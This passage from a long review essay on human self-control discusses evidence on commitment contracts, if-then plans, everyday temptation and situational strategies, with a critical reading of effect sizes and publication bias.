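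Carrera and colleagues add that the workers who showed more time inconsistency were more likely to choose targets, but only after using the contracts repeatedly. The workers' early choices seem to have involved some of the same errors as those of the gym members, who chose only once.

Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) describes an experiment in India with an offer much like the one at the gym. Drinkers could have money for certain, or the same amount only if they stayed sober. Carrera and colleagues report that take-up ranged from 31% to 55%. When commitment had a price, demand seems to have held up better than among Augenblick's students, few of whom would pay even 25 cents. People who give up money for a reason to stay sober are probably not doing so just to be polite. The drinkers also made the choice more than once, so those who disliked the arrangement could stop choosing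 it. This is good evidence that some people seriously want commitment, but it doesn't show that they choose the right amount. Schilbach also considered whether social pressure or confusion could explain some of the demand.

Other studies have mixed results on whether commitment attracts the people who need it. It seems to have attracted them among Augenblick's students. But Carrera and colleagues report that Sadoff and colleagues found that food shoppers with more time-inconsistent choices were less likely to commit. In the Philippine trial of locked savings accounts, present bias in choices about money predicted take-up among women but not men, and present bias in choices about rice or ice cream did not predict it for either.

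### Expecting to have more free time

People can also abandon their plans without being present-biased. A student may leave an essay until Thursday because she expects to be free then, only to find that she has a problem set to finish. Breig, Gibson and Shrader tested how much of procrastination comes from this kind of optimism in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020).

On the first morning of a two-week experiment, participants divided a set of tasks between later that day and two days later. That evening, they could move tasks to the later day unless they had agreed to do extra tasks to make the morning's choice final. At the start of the second week, the researchers showed some participants how much work they had put off and how far their actual bedtimes had been from their predictions. Everyone then faced the same choices again.

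The two explanations predict different responses when a participant learns that she put work off. If she is present-biased but knows how busy she will be, she shouldn't change how she divides the work, but may decide to pay for commitment. If she has been too optimistic about her free time, she should make a more realistic plan and then have less need to change it.

Breig and colleagues found both responses. Among people who had put off work in the first week, those who saw the information put off less in the second and became more willing to pay for commitment. The researchers then compared each informed procrastinator with a similar person who had not seen the information, and attributed the behaviour of 39% to optimism, 25% to present bias and 21% to both. The remaining 15% fitted neither explanation. These shares are rough, because many people would differ from a single match in one of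 these ways by chance alone. The overall difference between informed and uninformed procrastinators is firmer evidence that optimism matters.

An optimistic person has no reason to pay for commitment, because she expects to have time for everything. Commitment might not help her anyway, because if she binds herself to a plan that assumes a free evening, she still has to carry it out when a problem set is due that evening. She would do better to keep a record of how her last ten plans turned out.

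Information about past behaviour increased demand for commitment in this experiment but reduced it at the gym. One likely reason is that the two commitments worked differently. A participant who paid to make her morning choice final could not then move tasks to the later day, whereas a gym member who signed could still miss the target and lose $80, and the information made this seem more likely.

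### Borrowers who turned down a cheaper schedule

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial with about 4,500 clients of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City, some of whom had no choice about their commitment. A typical client hands over gold and borrows 70% of its value for three months. She can repay at any time before the loan is due, but if she doesn't repay in full, she loses the gold and anything she has already paid. On average, borrowers thought they had a 92% chance of getting their gold back, but 44% of loans ended in default.

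The researchers randomly gave some borrowers the usual contract and others a schedule of three monthly payments, with a 2% fee on any late payment. A third group could choose between the two, and only 11% chose the schedule. Yet requiring the schedule cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5%, and reduced the average cost of borrowing by 19%.

The schedule saved borrowers who wouldn't have chosen it an average of 192 pesos, or 6.8% of the loan. DiTraglia and colleagues estimated this by comparing borrowers who could choose the schedule with those who had to follow it. People who would choose the schedule follow it in either group, so any difference between the groups should come from the people who wouldn't (assuming that having a choice doesn't itself affect how people repay). There was no sign that the 11% who chose the schedule saved more, though with so few of them the comparison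 can't be very precise.

An average saving could hide many borrowers who lost money. From the data alone, the researchers can conclude only that at least 28% of borrowers saved money. When they used survey answers to predict the effect on different kinds of borrowers, they predicted that only about 1% would lose money. The schedule was still cheaper when they considered travel costs and other uses that borrowers might have had for the money. For impatience to explain why people refused the schedule, their discount rates would have to be above 1,000%.

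DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that overconfidence leads borrowers to turn down the repayment schedule, since a borrower who is certain she will repay sees no use for it and some risk of late fees. The schedule did save more money for borrowers who had been certain of getting their gold back. But these borrowers were no less likely than others to choose it, so the researchers offer overconfidence only as a possible explanation.

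The schedule may have worked without a well-chosen penalty because failing under it cost so little. Late fees were small, and the lender could collect them only from borrowers who eventually repaid, so a woman who lost her gold didn't lose a deposit as well. Lenders have little reason to offer such schedules, however, since they earn more from a default than from a repaid loan. (This lender was a non-profit.)

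### What people need to know about themselves

To choose a penalty well, a woman has to know roughly how strong the temptation will be, how often illness or a lack of money will give her a good reason to fail, and how she will react to the penalty. If she knows only that she tends to lapse, she may end up worse off than if she knew nothing, because she has a reason to sign up but doesn't know how large a penalty she needs.

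Years of lapses don't necessarily teach people to predict their own behavior. Most gym members went about as often from one month to the next, so they could have forecast their attendance well from last month's visits, but they still expected to go too often. The pawnshop lender had made over four million loans to more than a million clients in three years, so many of its borrowers must have pawned something before, and they were still far too hopeful. As John points out, a woman may have learned that she can't save on her own but still have no idea how she would behave under a contract.

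Payday borrowers are an encouraging exception. DiTraglia and colleagues note that in an American study, borrowers underestimated how often they would borrow again by only 4 percentage points. But they were less accurate about how they would respond to an incentive to avoid future loans, which they expected to work better than it did.

The data-entry workers had practice with the contract itself. They did the same job for a year under repeated targets, and lost half their pay for the work whenever they missed one. People also learn something from a single round under a contract. When John's savers had finished, the bank invited them to order the same account again. About two-thirds of those who had met their goals did so, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. But defaulting had cost those savers about a day's wage, and the 29% who reordered were willing to risk losing another.

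People could risk less while learning whether commitment works for them by starting with a small penalty for a short period and writing down beforehand how often they expect to succeed. A small penalty may fail where a larger one would work, so one failure is not a reason to give up on commitment altogether. Starting small is practical for someone who goes to the gym or makes deposits every week, but a smoker who seriously tries to quit once a year gets far less practice.

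## Trials of if-then plans and planned deliberation

A smoker who misjudges her willpower loses less with an if-then plan than under a contract, because she has no deposit to forfeit. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced these plans in 1993 as "implementation intentions", to help people act on goals they already have. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, report that only about half of the people who intend to exercise do so. According to Prestwich et al. (2015), in *Implementation Intentions*, a medium-to-large change in intention leads to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

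### Noticing the moment and acting on it

A woman whose goal is to "exercise more" still has to notice a good opportunity and decide how to use it, often when she is busy or tired. She could instead plan, "If I get off the train on a weekday evening, then I will walk to the gym before I go home." A plan can also protect a goal from an expected impulse. A dieter might plan that if someone offers doughnuts at a meeting, then she will pour herself a coffee.

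Gollwitzer's theory is that a plan makes the situation in its "if" part easier to notice, and lets the response in its "then" part start with little further thought. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe experiments on both claims in *Goal Implementation*. In one, students had to redeem a coupon on their way through a cafeteria, and half of them turned the directions into an if-then plan. Before setting off, all the students had to tell words from non-words as fast as possible. The planners were quicker to recognise words connected with the place in their plan, and more of them redeemed the coupon. Their quicker recognition statistically accounted for the link between planning and redeeming.

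In another experiment, people had to press a button whenever a number appeared, and some planned to press it especially fast for the number 3. Those who made this plan reacted faster to the 3, even while doing a demanding second task, which suggests that the response needed little attention. But pressing a button takes no resolve, so the experiment can't show that a plan makes it easier to resist temptation.

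Plans seem well suited to preventing forgetfulness. In a trial on breast self-examination, 64% of women who made a plan examined themselves, compared with 14% of those who didn't. Of the women without a plan who didn't examine themselves, 70% said they had forgotten. A smoker outside a bar can hardly help noticing the cigarette, but her response has to start before she has talked herself into smoking. Bieleke and colleagues list a review of trials on quitting in which plans had a smaller effect than most reviews have found for plans in general.

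Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer also report that plans have a particularly large effect on people who have just used up their self-control on another task. This is hard to believe now that large replications have found almost no ego depletion, the drop in self-control that such a task is supposed to cause. If the first task barely tired anyone, tiredness can't explain why plans helped so much afterwards.

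### How the estimate shrank

Researchers usually report the effect of planning as d, the difference between the average results of people with and without a plan, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found a d of 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, such as behaviour, emotion and thinking. The Behavioral Scientist's online summary, *Implementation Intentions*, gives 0.27 as the figure for behaviour and also lists the overall averages below. The last column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen planner does better than a randomly chosen person without a plan, assuming results follow a bell curve.

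| Tests pooled | d | Chance that the planner does better |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, 2006 | 0.65 | 68% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 60% |
| Tests of behaviour among the 642 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 642 tests, corrected by trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 60% |
| 642 tests, corrected by robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 0.15 | 54% |

A coin toss would give 50%. Gollwitzer and Sheeran worked on both reviews, so the lower estimate doesn't come from hostile critics.

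The two corrections for publication bias differ because they rest on different assumptions about which studies are missing. Small studies vary more by chance than large ones, but if researchers published everything, the small studies should scatter evenly above and below the average. If there is a gap on one side, trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies that mirror those on the other side. Here it barely changed the average. But journals may also reject studies because their results aren't statistically significant, and trim-and-fill often corrects too little for this.

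Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages the estimates from many possible explanations of the data, giving more weight to those that fit better. Some explanations assume no publication bias, others assume that significant results are more likely to be published, and others assume that small studies exaggerate effects. The drop to 0.15 therefore suggests that explanations with substantial bias fitted the data well. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.08 to 0.22, still indicates some benefit.

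The figure of 0.15 covers all outcomes. Before the correction, the effect on behaviour was below average, so the corrected effect on behaviour alone may be smaller than 0.15. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, describe how estimates also shrank across reviews of healthy eating. The first review found a d of 0.51 but noted that some of its studies had poor control groups. Two later reviews found 0.33 and 0.26, and the 0.26 fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias.

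Choosing which studies to leave out can matter as much as statistical corrections. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect of 0.31. The average falls to 0.18 without small studies that had unusually large effects, but rises to 0.52 without studies at high risk of bias.

A small effect may still be worth having, because making a plan takes a few minutes. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial with 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked people whether they intended to vote, then when they would go, where from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to get these calls and 42.9% among those assigned to get none. Many people in the first group never answered the phone, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage points. Some of that effect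 could come from the call itself rather than the planning.

In a much smaller trial, 114 women at an English medical practice returned questionnaires about cervical screening. Some of the questionnaires asked them to plan when, where and how they would make an appointment. Within three months, 92% of the women asked to plan had attended screening, compared with 69% of the others. These women were already keen to be screened, and only half of those who received the questionnaire returned it.

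### What makes a plan work better

Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects when they took the if-then form, when people were highly motivated, and when people rehearsed them. Chou's guide for designers, *Implementation Intentions*, gives the effects as 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for simple schedules, and as 0.45 with rehearsal and 0.33 without it.

These comparisons are between studies that may have differed in other ways too. Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that Sheeran and colleagues could classify a plan as if-then only when they could find out its wording. This favoured laboratory studies, in which the experimenter usually wrote the plan. The 0.43 may therefore partly reflect that results are easier to get in a laboratory.

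A randomised trial gives better evidence on the wording. Chapman and colleagues asked 557 young adults to plan how to eat more fruit and vegetables, with instructions as similar as possible except that some had to use the if-then form. Intake rose by 66% more in the if-then group than among people who could word their plans as they liked, though this could still be a small amount of food. Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled 12 comparisons with 2,399 people, all testing plans in the strict if-then form, and found that planners reported eating about 0.29 of a portion (roughly 23 grams) a day more than the control groups. All these figures come from people's own reports of what they ate.

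If-then plans only help people carry out goals they already have. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe research in which plans greatly helped people with a strong goal and did nothing for people with a weak one. In another experiment, a plan stopped affecting people once they heard that they no longer had to reach the goal. Plans are therefore well suited to helping people act on preferences they endorse, but would probably do little for a smoker who is trying to quit only to please her doctor.

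### Gym members who planned their visits

Exercise has been harder to change. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) found in a field experiment that planning visits made no difference for gym members. This is less surprising given that two reviews of planning and physical activity, listed by Bieleke and colleagues, found average effects of 0.24 and 0.25. If publication bias has inflated these as much as it seems to have inflated the overall average, the true effect on exercise is small and would often not show up in a single trial.

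Gym visits might respond less than the average outcome for several reasons. A gym member has to keep to her plan week after week, despite late meetings and colds, whereas someone who plans to vote has to follow through only once. People also naturally plan gym visits by day and hour. Melum and Martiny-Huenger do not count "going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" as an if-then plan, because the planner may not see or hear anything at that time that reminds her to run.

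The member may also remember but not feel like going. A plan doesn't reduce the effort of a visit or make its later benefit feel larger. It could still help if she sets off before weighing the effort against the benefit, but a trip to the gym gives her plenty of time to weigh them.

Finally, self-reports may inflate the average effect, because someone who has just written a plan may overstate how well she kept it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites earlier reviews of planning in which effects on health behaviour ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively, and from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported it themselves.

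### Planning to think carefully

An if-then plan can specify a way of thinking instead of a particular action. This is useful when a person knows she is likely to decide badly but can't tell in advance which action will be best.

In a 2017 study described by Bieleke and colleagues, Doerflinger and colleagues tested this with 102 students who played a computerised poker game. Each player could see two cards of her own and had to pay to turn over five shared cards one by one. She could drop out when her chances looked poor. Some students planned: "If the situation looks unfavourable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" Others planned to decide quickly and spontaneously, and a third group just aimed to make as much money as possible. Everyone became less willing to pay as the odds worsened, but those who had planned to deliberate adjusted the most. They also took the longest to decide, so they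 seem to have thought harder.

Another study examined people's tendency to keep spending on a failing project because they chose it. Students in groups of three played the role of a city council building a kindergarten. Some groups made an if-then plan that whenever they were about to make an investment decision, they would judge the project as neutral observers who weren't responsible for earlier decisions. Other groups set the same goal without an if-then plan. As the news about the project went from good to mixed to bad, only the groups with the plan cut their spending. A second experiment had the same result.

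More thinking doesn't always bring people closer to what they endorse. In an experiment by Bieleke and others, one student proposed how to divide 20 points, worth money, and another could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Some recipients planned to tell themselves "Use your brain!" if they began to act hastily, and others planned to tell themselves to listen to their guts if they began to ponder. The first group accepted more offers of 3 points or fewer and so earned more, but a person might calmly think that such a stingy offer deserves a refusal.

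Deliberation is also risky for someone facing temptation. Each new card in the poker game gave players information, but the smoker outside the bar learns nothing new about cigarettes, and the longer she thinks, the more chances she has to find an excuse. Holton would advise her not to reconsider her resolution. If she can't avoid it, planning to judge her excuse as a neutral observer might be safer than planning to think hard, though none of these experiments tempted people with something they had resolved to give up.

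### Ignoring a cue, talking to oneself and imagining obstacles

According to *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015), planning to ignore a doughnut or to do something else instead works better for a dieter than the most obvious plan, "if I see a doughnut, then I will not eat it". But studies of physical endurance show that planning to ignore something can also go wrong.

In one trial, 156 students in groups of three twice held up a medicine ball for as long as they could. Between rounds, some groups planned that if their muscles hurt, they would ignore the pain and tell themselves "I can do it!" or "We can do it!" Comparison groups adopted the same strategies without the if-then form. Groups with the "we" plan held the ball for 20 seconds longer in the second round than in the first, while their comparison groups held it for 18 seconds less. Groups with the "I" plan held it for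 31 seconds less, and their comparison groups for 49 seconds less.

Bieleke and colleagues take this as evidence that the plans helped. But the groups that went on to make the "we" plan had held the ball for only 140 seconds in the first round, when the other three sets of groups averaged between 191 and 213. They had the most room to improve, and even in the second round they held the ball for less time than their comparison groups.

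In two similar experiments, women held a pair of interlinked rings apart for as long as possible. In neither experiment did planning to ignore the strain and say "Keep going!" help them last longer. In one, the planners tired faster and reported more exertion by the end, 9.4 on a scale up to about 11, compared with 8.2 without a plan. Bieleke and colleagues suggest that trying to ignore a sensation may bring it to mind more often. The same could happen to a smoker who plans to ignore her craving. Because the plans combined ignoring with self-talk, the experiments can't show how well self-talk works alone.

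Plans that people adapt to their own difficulties have had some better results. In a study of 107 competitive tennis players, some made four plans each the day before a match, choosing obstacles and responses from lists. Players, coaches and teammates then rated how they had played compared with earlier matches, and the planners did better than players who had only set a goal. In another trial, 133 British office workers got a sheet listing obstacles to exercise and possible responses. Those who drew lines between them to form plans reported more activity two months later, while those who only ticked the relevant items reported less. Linking the responses to one general temptation not to exercise worked as well as linking them to ten specific obstacles.

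In a technique called mental contrasting, a person imagines achieving a goal and then imagines the main obstacle to it, before making an if-then plan for that obstacle. For example, a smoker who assumes that her friends' offers are the problem may realise, when she imagines the evening, that she usually gives in on the walk home and needs a plan for passing the tobacconist.

Bieleke and colleagues consider this technique effective and flexible, since people can use it for any goal. Researchers have to compare the whole exercise with a plan alone to find out whether the imagining adds anything. Combining imagination with planning doesn't always work. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports null results from two randomised trials, although mental simulation is a broader term that need not involve imagining an obstacle.

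### When circumstances change

Someone watching for one opportunity may miss others. Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) had 56 students listen to a story and type the first letter of every five-letter word. They told all the students that two of the words would be "Laura" and "mouse", and had some of them make if-then plans for these. On average, the planners caught more instances of the two words than the other students did (21.4 compared with 19.7), but fewer of the other five-letter words (10.6 compared with 12.4). Both groups caught about the same number of words in total (32.0 for the planners and 32.1 for the others).

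A plan can also make people worse at their task. In an experiment on web browsing, students had to find out when the actor Bill Murray was born, and some planned to look it up when they reached the film database IMDb. Those with the plan did better than students without one if they came across IMDb, but worse if they came across only Wikipedia, which would have worked just as well.

People may also carry out a planned response in the wrong situation. Bieleke et al. (2018), in *More Than Planned*, had students sort shapes by pressing keys. A plan for one shape cut the average response time for that shape from 721 to 624 milliseconds. But when a similar-looking shape needed a different key, students with a plan pressed the right key 90.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for students who had only a goal.

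This tendency to carry a plan over to similar situations can be helpful. In a driving simulator, drivers who had planned what to do after being stuck in stationary traffic also sped less after being stuck behind a slow vehicle. Plans for traffic lights turning red did not reduce speeding in that situation. A smoker's plan for the bar might also work at a party, but not when she is alone at home.

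People can give up a plan when keeping it becomes expensive. Legrand and colleagues had students pick matching cards as fast as possible, and picking the card that appeared first had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with a plan picked that card 72% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment and 70% in the last, while students with only a goal went from 74% to 60%. When the consequence was losing money, the planners fell from 72% to 31%, a steeper drop than among the others, who went from 60% to 39%. A plan therefore seems to help people put up with small discomforts without making them ignore larger costs.

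A failing plan is harder to give up when people haven't noticed that it is failing. In a maze experiment, people planned to press a button whenever a green arrow appeared, because the experimenter had told them that the arrow marked a shortcut. It did so only 30% of the time. When people had to discover this for themselves, those with the plan were slower to stop pressing the button than those with only a goal.

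Bieleke and colleagues warn that trying to solve this problem by making several plans, or by adding a plan B, may make the plans less effective. Feedback worked better in the maze. When the experimenter told people outright that they were failing, the planners were no longer slow to give up the faulty plan. A smoker with nobody to tell her could get similar feedback from a diary.

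## Diary and survey studies of everyday temptation

A diary can also show how often temptation arises, which matters for the third way of guarding against it, arranging one's life so that it seldom arises. But people who write up their day in the evening are likely to forget many small desires. Psychologists therefore use experience sampling, in which they signal people at random times and ask what they want at that moment, whether it conflicts with their goals and what they did about it.

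### A week of desires

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg a handheld device that beeped seven times a day for a week. Participants were mostly students, and their average age was 25. Each beep prompted them to report any desire they had felt in the past half hour, including what it was for, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even a little. They answered 92% of the beeps and reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink.

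Of these desires, 47% conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and 9% conflicted strongly. People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't resist, but on only 17% of those they tried to resist. Even when they tried to resist a desire they had rated "irresistible", they acted on it only about 26% of the time.

These figures may make resistance look more effective than it is. Someone who has just eaten cake may not remember trying to resist it, and someone who is holding out when the device beeps may give in ten minutes later. People may also resist most where giving in would be hard anyway. They resisted 47% of their desires at work, for example, but only 31% at home.

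Resistance also depended on circumstances. Resisting made little difference when people were very drunk. They acted on 55% of the desires they resisted and 66% of those they didn't. People tried to resist a desire 28% of the time when others were already doing what they wanted to do, compared with 38% otherwise.

### People who score high on self-control

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their self-control. Hofmann and colleagues did not find that high scorers resisted more often or more successfully. The table compares people one standard deviation above the average score with people one standard deviation below it.

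| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of desires (0 to 7) | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Average conflict with other goals (0 to 4) | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Desires resisted, at the same level of conflict | 35% | 42% |

The differences are small. High scorers had about as many desires as low scorers and acted on them about as often, but their desires conflicted less with their goals.

High scorers might have the same desires as everyone else and just feel less conflicted about them. To check this, Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 other people how problematic each kind of desire is for the average person. High scorers tended to have the less problematic kinds, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). Hofmann and colleagues concluded that people with good self-control mostly avoid temptations instead of fighting them. But they never asked the participants whether they had avoided anything.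 They inferred avoidance from the lack of troublesome desires.

Avoidance also doesn't explain why high scorers resisted less often at the same level of conflict. Perhaps they choose which desires to indulge, and part of good self-control is knowing which ones do no harm. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel et al. (2026) question the common view that people with high self-control are unusually disciplined. They cite a study in which people with more self-control ate more unhealthy snacks after exerting self-control on an earlier task.

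### Whether resisting helps people reach their goals

Resisting a desire is useful only if it brings a person closer to what she endorses. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017), in *What's So Great About Self-Control*, tested whether it does with 159 first-year students at McGill University. Each student named four goals for the term, such as learning French or getting a certain grade average. Three weeks later, the students received five text messages a day for a week, asking about their desires. At the end of the term, they rated their progress towards each goal.

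Milyavskaya and Inzlicht measured temptation by multiplying the strength of each desire by how much it conflicted with the student's goals. Students whose average level of temptation was higher made less progress toward their goals. How hard they tried to resist made no detectable difference, and the data favoured, by about 24 to 1, a model in which resistance had no effect. The results were mostly similar when the researchers counted how often students resisted successfully.

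Temptation accounted for only about 2% of all the variation in progress. Its standardised coefficient was −0.50 (95% confidence interval −0.98 to −0.02), but only about 9% of the variation in progress was between students. The rest was between the different goals of the same student.

Students also made no more progress on the goals for which they were less tempted than on their other goals. If temptation itself were holding them back, we would expect it to do the most harm to the goals it conflicted with. Some other difference between students may explain the link between temptation and lower progress, such as a gloomy outlook that leads a student both to report more temptation and to rate her progress lower. The link remained when Milyavskaya and Inzlicht adjusted for trait self-control and for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, but they couldn't rule out every such difference.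 About a third of the students also did not complete the final questionnaire.

The students felt more mentally exhausted when they were tempted, even if they didn't resist. Those who felt more exhausted in general made less progress. The large replications that found almost no ego depletion measured performance on a second task rather than how tired people felt, so they don't contradict this.

### Good habits

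Galla and Duckworth (2015), in *More than Resisting Temptation*, tested whether habits explain why people with good self-control do well with little effort. Someone who runs every morning out of habit, for example, doesn't have to resist staying in bed. Across six studies with 2,274 people, those with more self-control had stronger habits, such as eating healthy snacks, exercising and sleeping at regular times. These habits statistically accounted for at least part of the link between self-control and better outcomes.

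In one of these studies, teenagers rated their self-control before a five-day meditation retreat. Those who rated themselves higher had stronger meditation habits three months later and were more likely to meet their practice goals. In another, study habits helped explain the link between self-control and homework, grades and staying in college after the first year. Grades and staying in college are objective measures, so these results don't depend entirely on students' self-reports.

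Other researchers have found the same pattern for unhealthy snacking, and *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit* (Gillebaart and Adriaanse, 2017) found it for exercise among people at a gym. A meta-analysis by de Ridder and colleagues, quoted in *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying*, found that self-control was more strongly related to automatic behaviour than to anything else it examined, with correlations of 0.36 for desirable automatic behaviours and −0.40 for undesirable ones.

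But someone who exercises often will probably say that exercise is a habit, whatever got her started. Measuring self-control first, as in the meditation study, makes it less likely that the habit produced the self-control. It still doesn't show that the habit kept the teenagers meditating, since those who liked meditation most would have been more likely both to form the habit and to meet their goals.

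### Avoiding temptation or feeling it less

Some people may meet fewer temptations because they feel weaker impulses, without having arranged to avoid temptation. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a personality questionnaire measuring responsiveness to rewards had stronger desires, but not more of them. In *Don't Mind If I Do*, people with high self-control felt less aversion to studying, working and eating healthily, which statistically accounted for some of their better behaviour. There was no such result for exercise.

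How tempted people are also depends on why they pursue a goal. In *Saying “No” to Temptation*, Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues (2015) found that people who pursued a goal because they wanted to were less tempted by things that would disrupt it, but didn't exert more self-control. A student who enjoys French may have no trouble ignoring her phone during a lesson.

If people with good self-control succeed by avoiding temptation, a smoker can copy them by going to a café instead of a bar, but copying their routines may not help her if they succeed because they never much wanted a cigarette. Surveys and experience sampling can't show which explanation is right, because they record desires only after both a person's temperament and her surroundings have shaped them. To find out whether avoidance helps, researchers have to ask randomly chosen people to practise it.

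### Five points at which to meet an impulse

*Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (Duckworth, Gendler and Gross, 2016) classifies ways of dealing with temptation by when they take effect. In its model, an impulse starts with a situation in which a person notices something, judges how appealing it is and then feels an urge to act. Acting changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. The person can intervene at five points in this cycle.

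Suppose a woman has to write a report and keeps checking her phone.

1. **Choosing the situation.** She goes to the library and leaves her phone at home.
2. **Changing the situation.** If she has to work at home, she turns the phone off and puts it in another room.
3. **Directing attention.** If she needs it on her desk in case her child's school calls, she turns it face down and keeps her eyes on the paragraph she is writing.
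4. **Reappraising.** When it buzzes, she tells herself that it is probably a message about someone's lunch, and that reading it will cost her ten minutes.
5. **Suppressing the response.** She still wants to look, and stops her hand on its way to the phone.

The first two are situational strategies, and the other three are mental. Many of the mechanisms in earlier sections fit into this sequence. For example, a locked savings account changes the situation, and Holton's advice not to reconsider a resolution is largely about directing attention. An if-then plan can prepare a person to act at any of the five points.

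Duckworth, Gendler and Gross argue that earlier strategies are likely to work better because impulses tend to grow stronger over time. If the woman reads one message, she may see three more and want to answer them all. Acting early can also spare her the struggle. Duckworth recommends putting the phone out of reach. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Control May Lie at the Heart of Student Success*, she calls avoiding such conflicts "much more efficient, and less torturous over time".

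### Testing whether earlier is better

Some of the best direct evidence for this claim comes from *A Stitch in Time* (Duckworth, White and colleagues, 2016). In two field experiments, students who had to change their situation did better than students who had to rely on willpower or received no strategy. Students also rated early strategies as far more effective than late ones, though these ratings show only what they believed.

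Other studies have not consistently agreed. *Working from home during the COVID‐19 crisis* cites two that found strategies at different stages about equally effective, and one with mixed results. Its own survey linked better job performance to one strategy for changing the situation and one for thinking differently about the work. The more recent *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* also describes the evidence as mixed.

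Comparisons of the strategies people choose for themselves are hard to interpret. If someone suppresses an urge only after everything else has failed, she will use suppression mostly against her strongest urges. Suppression will then fail often, even if the other strategies would have worked no better against those urges. Experiments that assign people a strategy at random avoid this problem.

Davydenko, Kolbuszewska and Peetz (2021), in *A meta-analysis of financial self-control strategies*, pooled 29 studies of saving and spending with 12,316 participants. They distinguished proactive strategies, which people use before they face a temptation, from reactive ones, which they use while facing it. The average effect of the strategies was 0.57 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person using a strategy would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 66 times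 in 100. The average effect was 0.56 in the 11 studies of proactive strategies and 0.58 in the 18 studies of reactive ones.

Much of this apparently strong evidence against the claim that earlier is better depends on how the researchers classified the strategies. In 13 of the 18 reactive studies, the difference was the form of the money, such as cash instead of a card, or one $5 bill instead of five $1 bills. Davydenko and colleagues classified paying in cash as reactive because people did it while shopping in the experiment. They point out that, outside the laboratory, a shopper would have to plan ahead and get the cash first. This would change the situation before the temptation arose.

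The meta-analysis also left out both ends of the sequence, since it included no strategies that consisted of staying away from tempting places or simply suppressing an urge. Staying away is common advice, however. Davydenko and colleagues collected 852 self-control tips from websites about money, and 139 of them were to avoid tempting places, people or activities.

The estimated average effect is probably too high as well. Davydenko and colleagues found signs that studies with small or null effects had gone unpublished, possibly more often for reactive strategies than proactive ones. The results also varied widely across studies, and the confidence interval for proactive strategies ran from 0.30 to 0.83. The meta-analysis therefore supports the use of some of these strategies, but it can't show whether people should intervene early or late.

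Experience sampling is likely to miss the successes of early strategies, because someone who leaves her phone at home and never thinks about it has no conflict to report. Davydenko and colleagues cite a study in which people successfully used proactive strategies in only 9% of their self-control conflicts, but that figure would leave out cases like the phone. A fairer test would assign some people to change their surroundings and others to resist temptation, then compare how much work they finished over several months.

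Even if early strategies work better, people can't always use them. They have to foresee the temptation and have some control over the situation, and those who overrate their own restraint may see no need to prepare. Some tasks are also unpleasant in themselves, so there is no temptation to remove. The woman with the report can leave her phone at home, but she still has to write the report. In another study that Davydenko and colleagues describe, people found it easier to keep going with unpleasant tasks when they thought about the benefits, monitored their progress or told themselves they had nearly finished.

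## Clinical and legal practice of binding oneself through others

Another person can help the woman work on her report by holding her phone. Suppose she gives it to a friend at nine in the morning and makes him promise to keep it until six, whatever she says. At three o'clock she asks for it back and releases him from the promise. Handing it over would let down the woman who asked for his help that morning, but refusing would keep an adult from her own property.

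Schelling (1982) asked in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* whom a helper should obey in a case like this. Doctors and judges face the same question with much more at stake.

### The earlier wish or the later one

Schelling starts with Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken his leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the wound with a hot iron. Ahab begs him not to, but three sailors hold him down. Later he shows no grudge, and Schelling assumes his audience will side with the sailors.

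One reason to side with a person's calmer self is that the other self seems to overlook the consequences. A man who won't get out of bed can't yet picture being late for work, and a drunk man asking for his car keys isn't thinking about the risk. Another reason is that the helper will have to explain himself to the sober man the next day. Schelling reports a third reason from Elster, who noticed that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, and proposed treating the planner as the authentic one. Finally, being able to make binding promises lets people do more, because others will rely on them, so perhaps a free person should also be able to bind herself.

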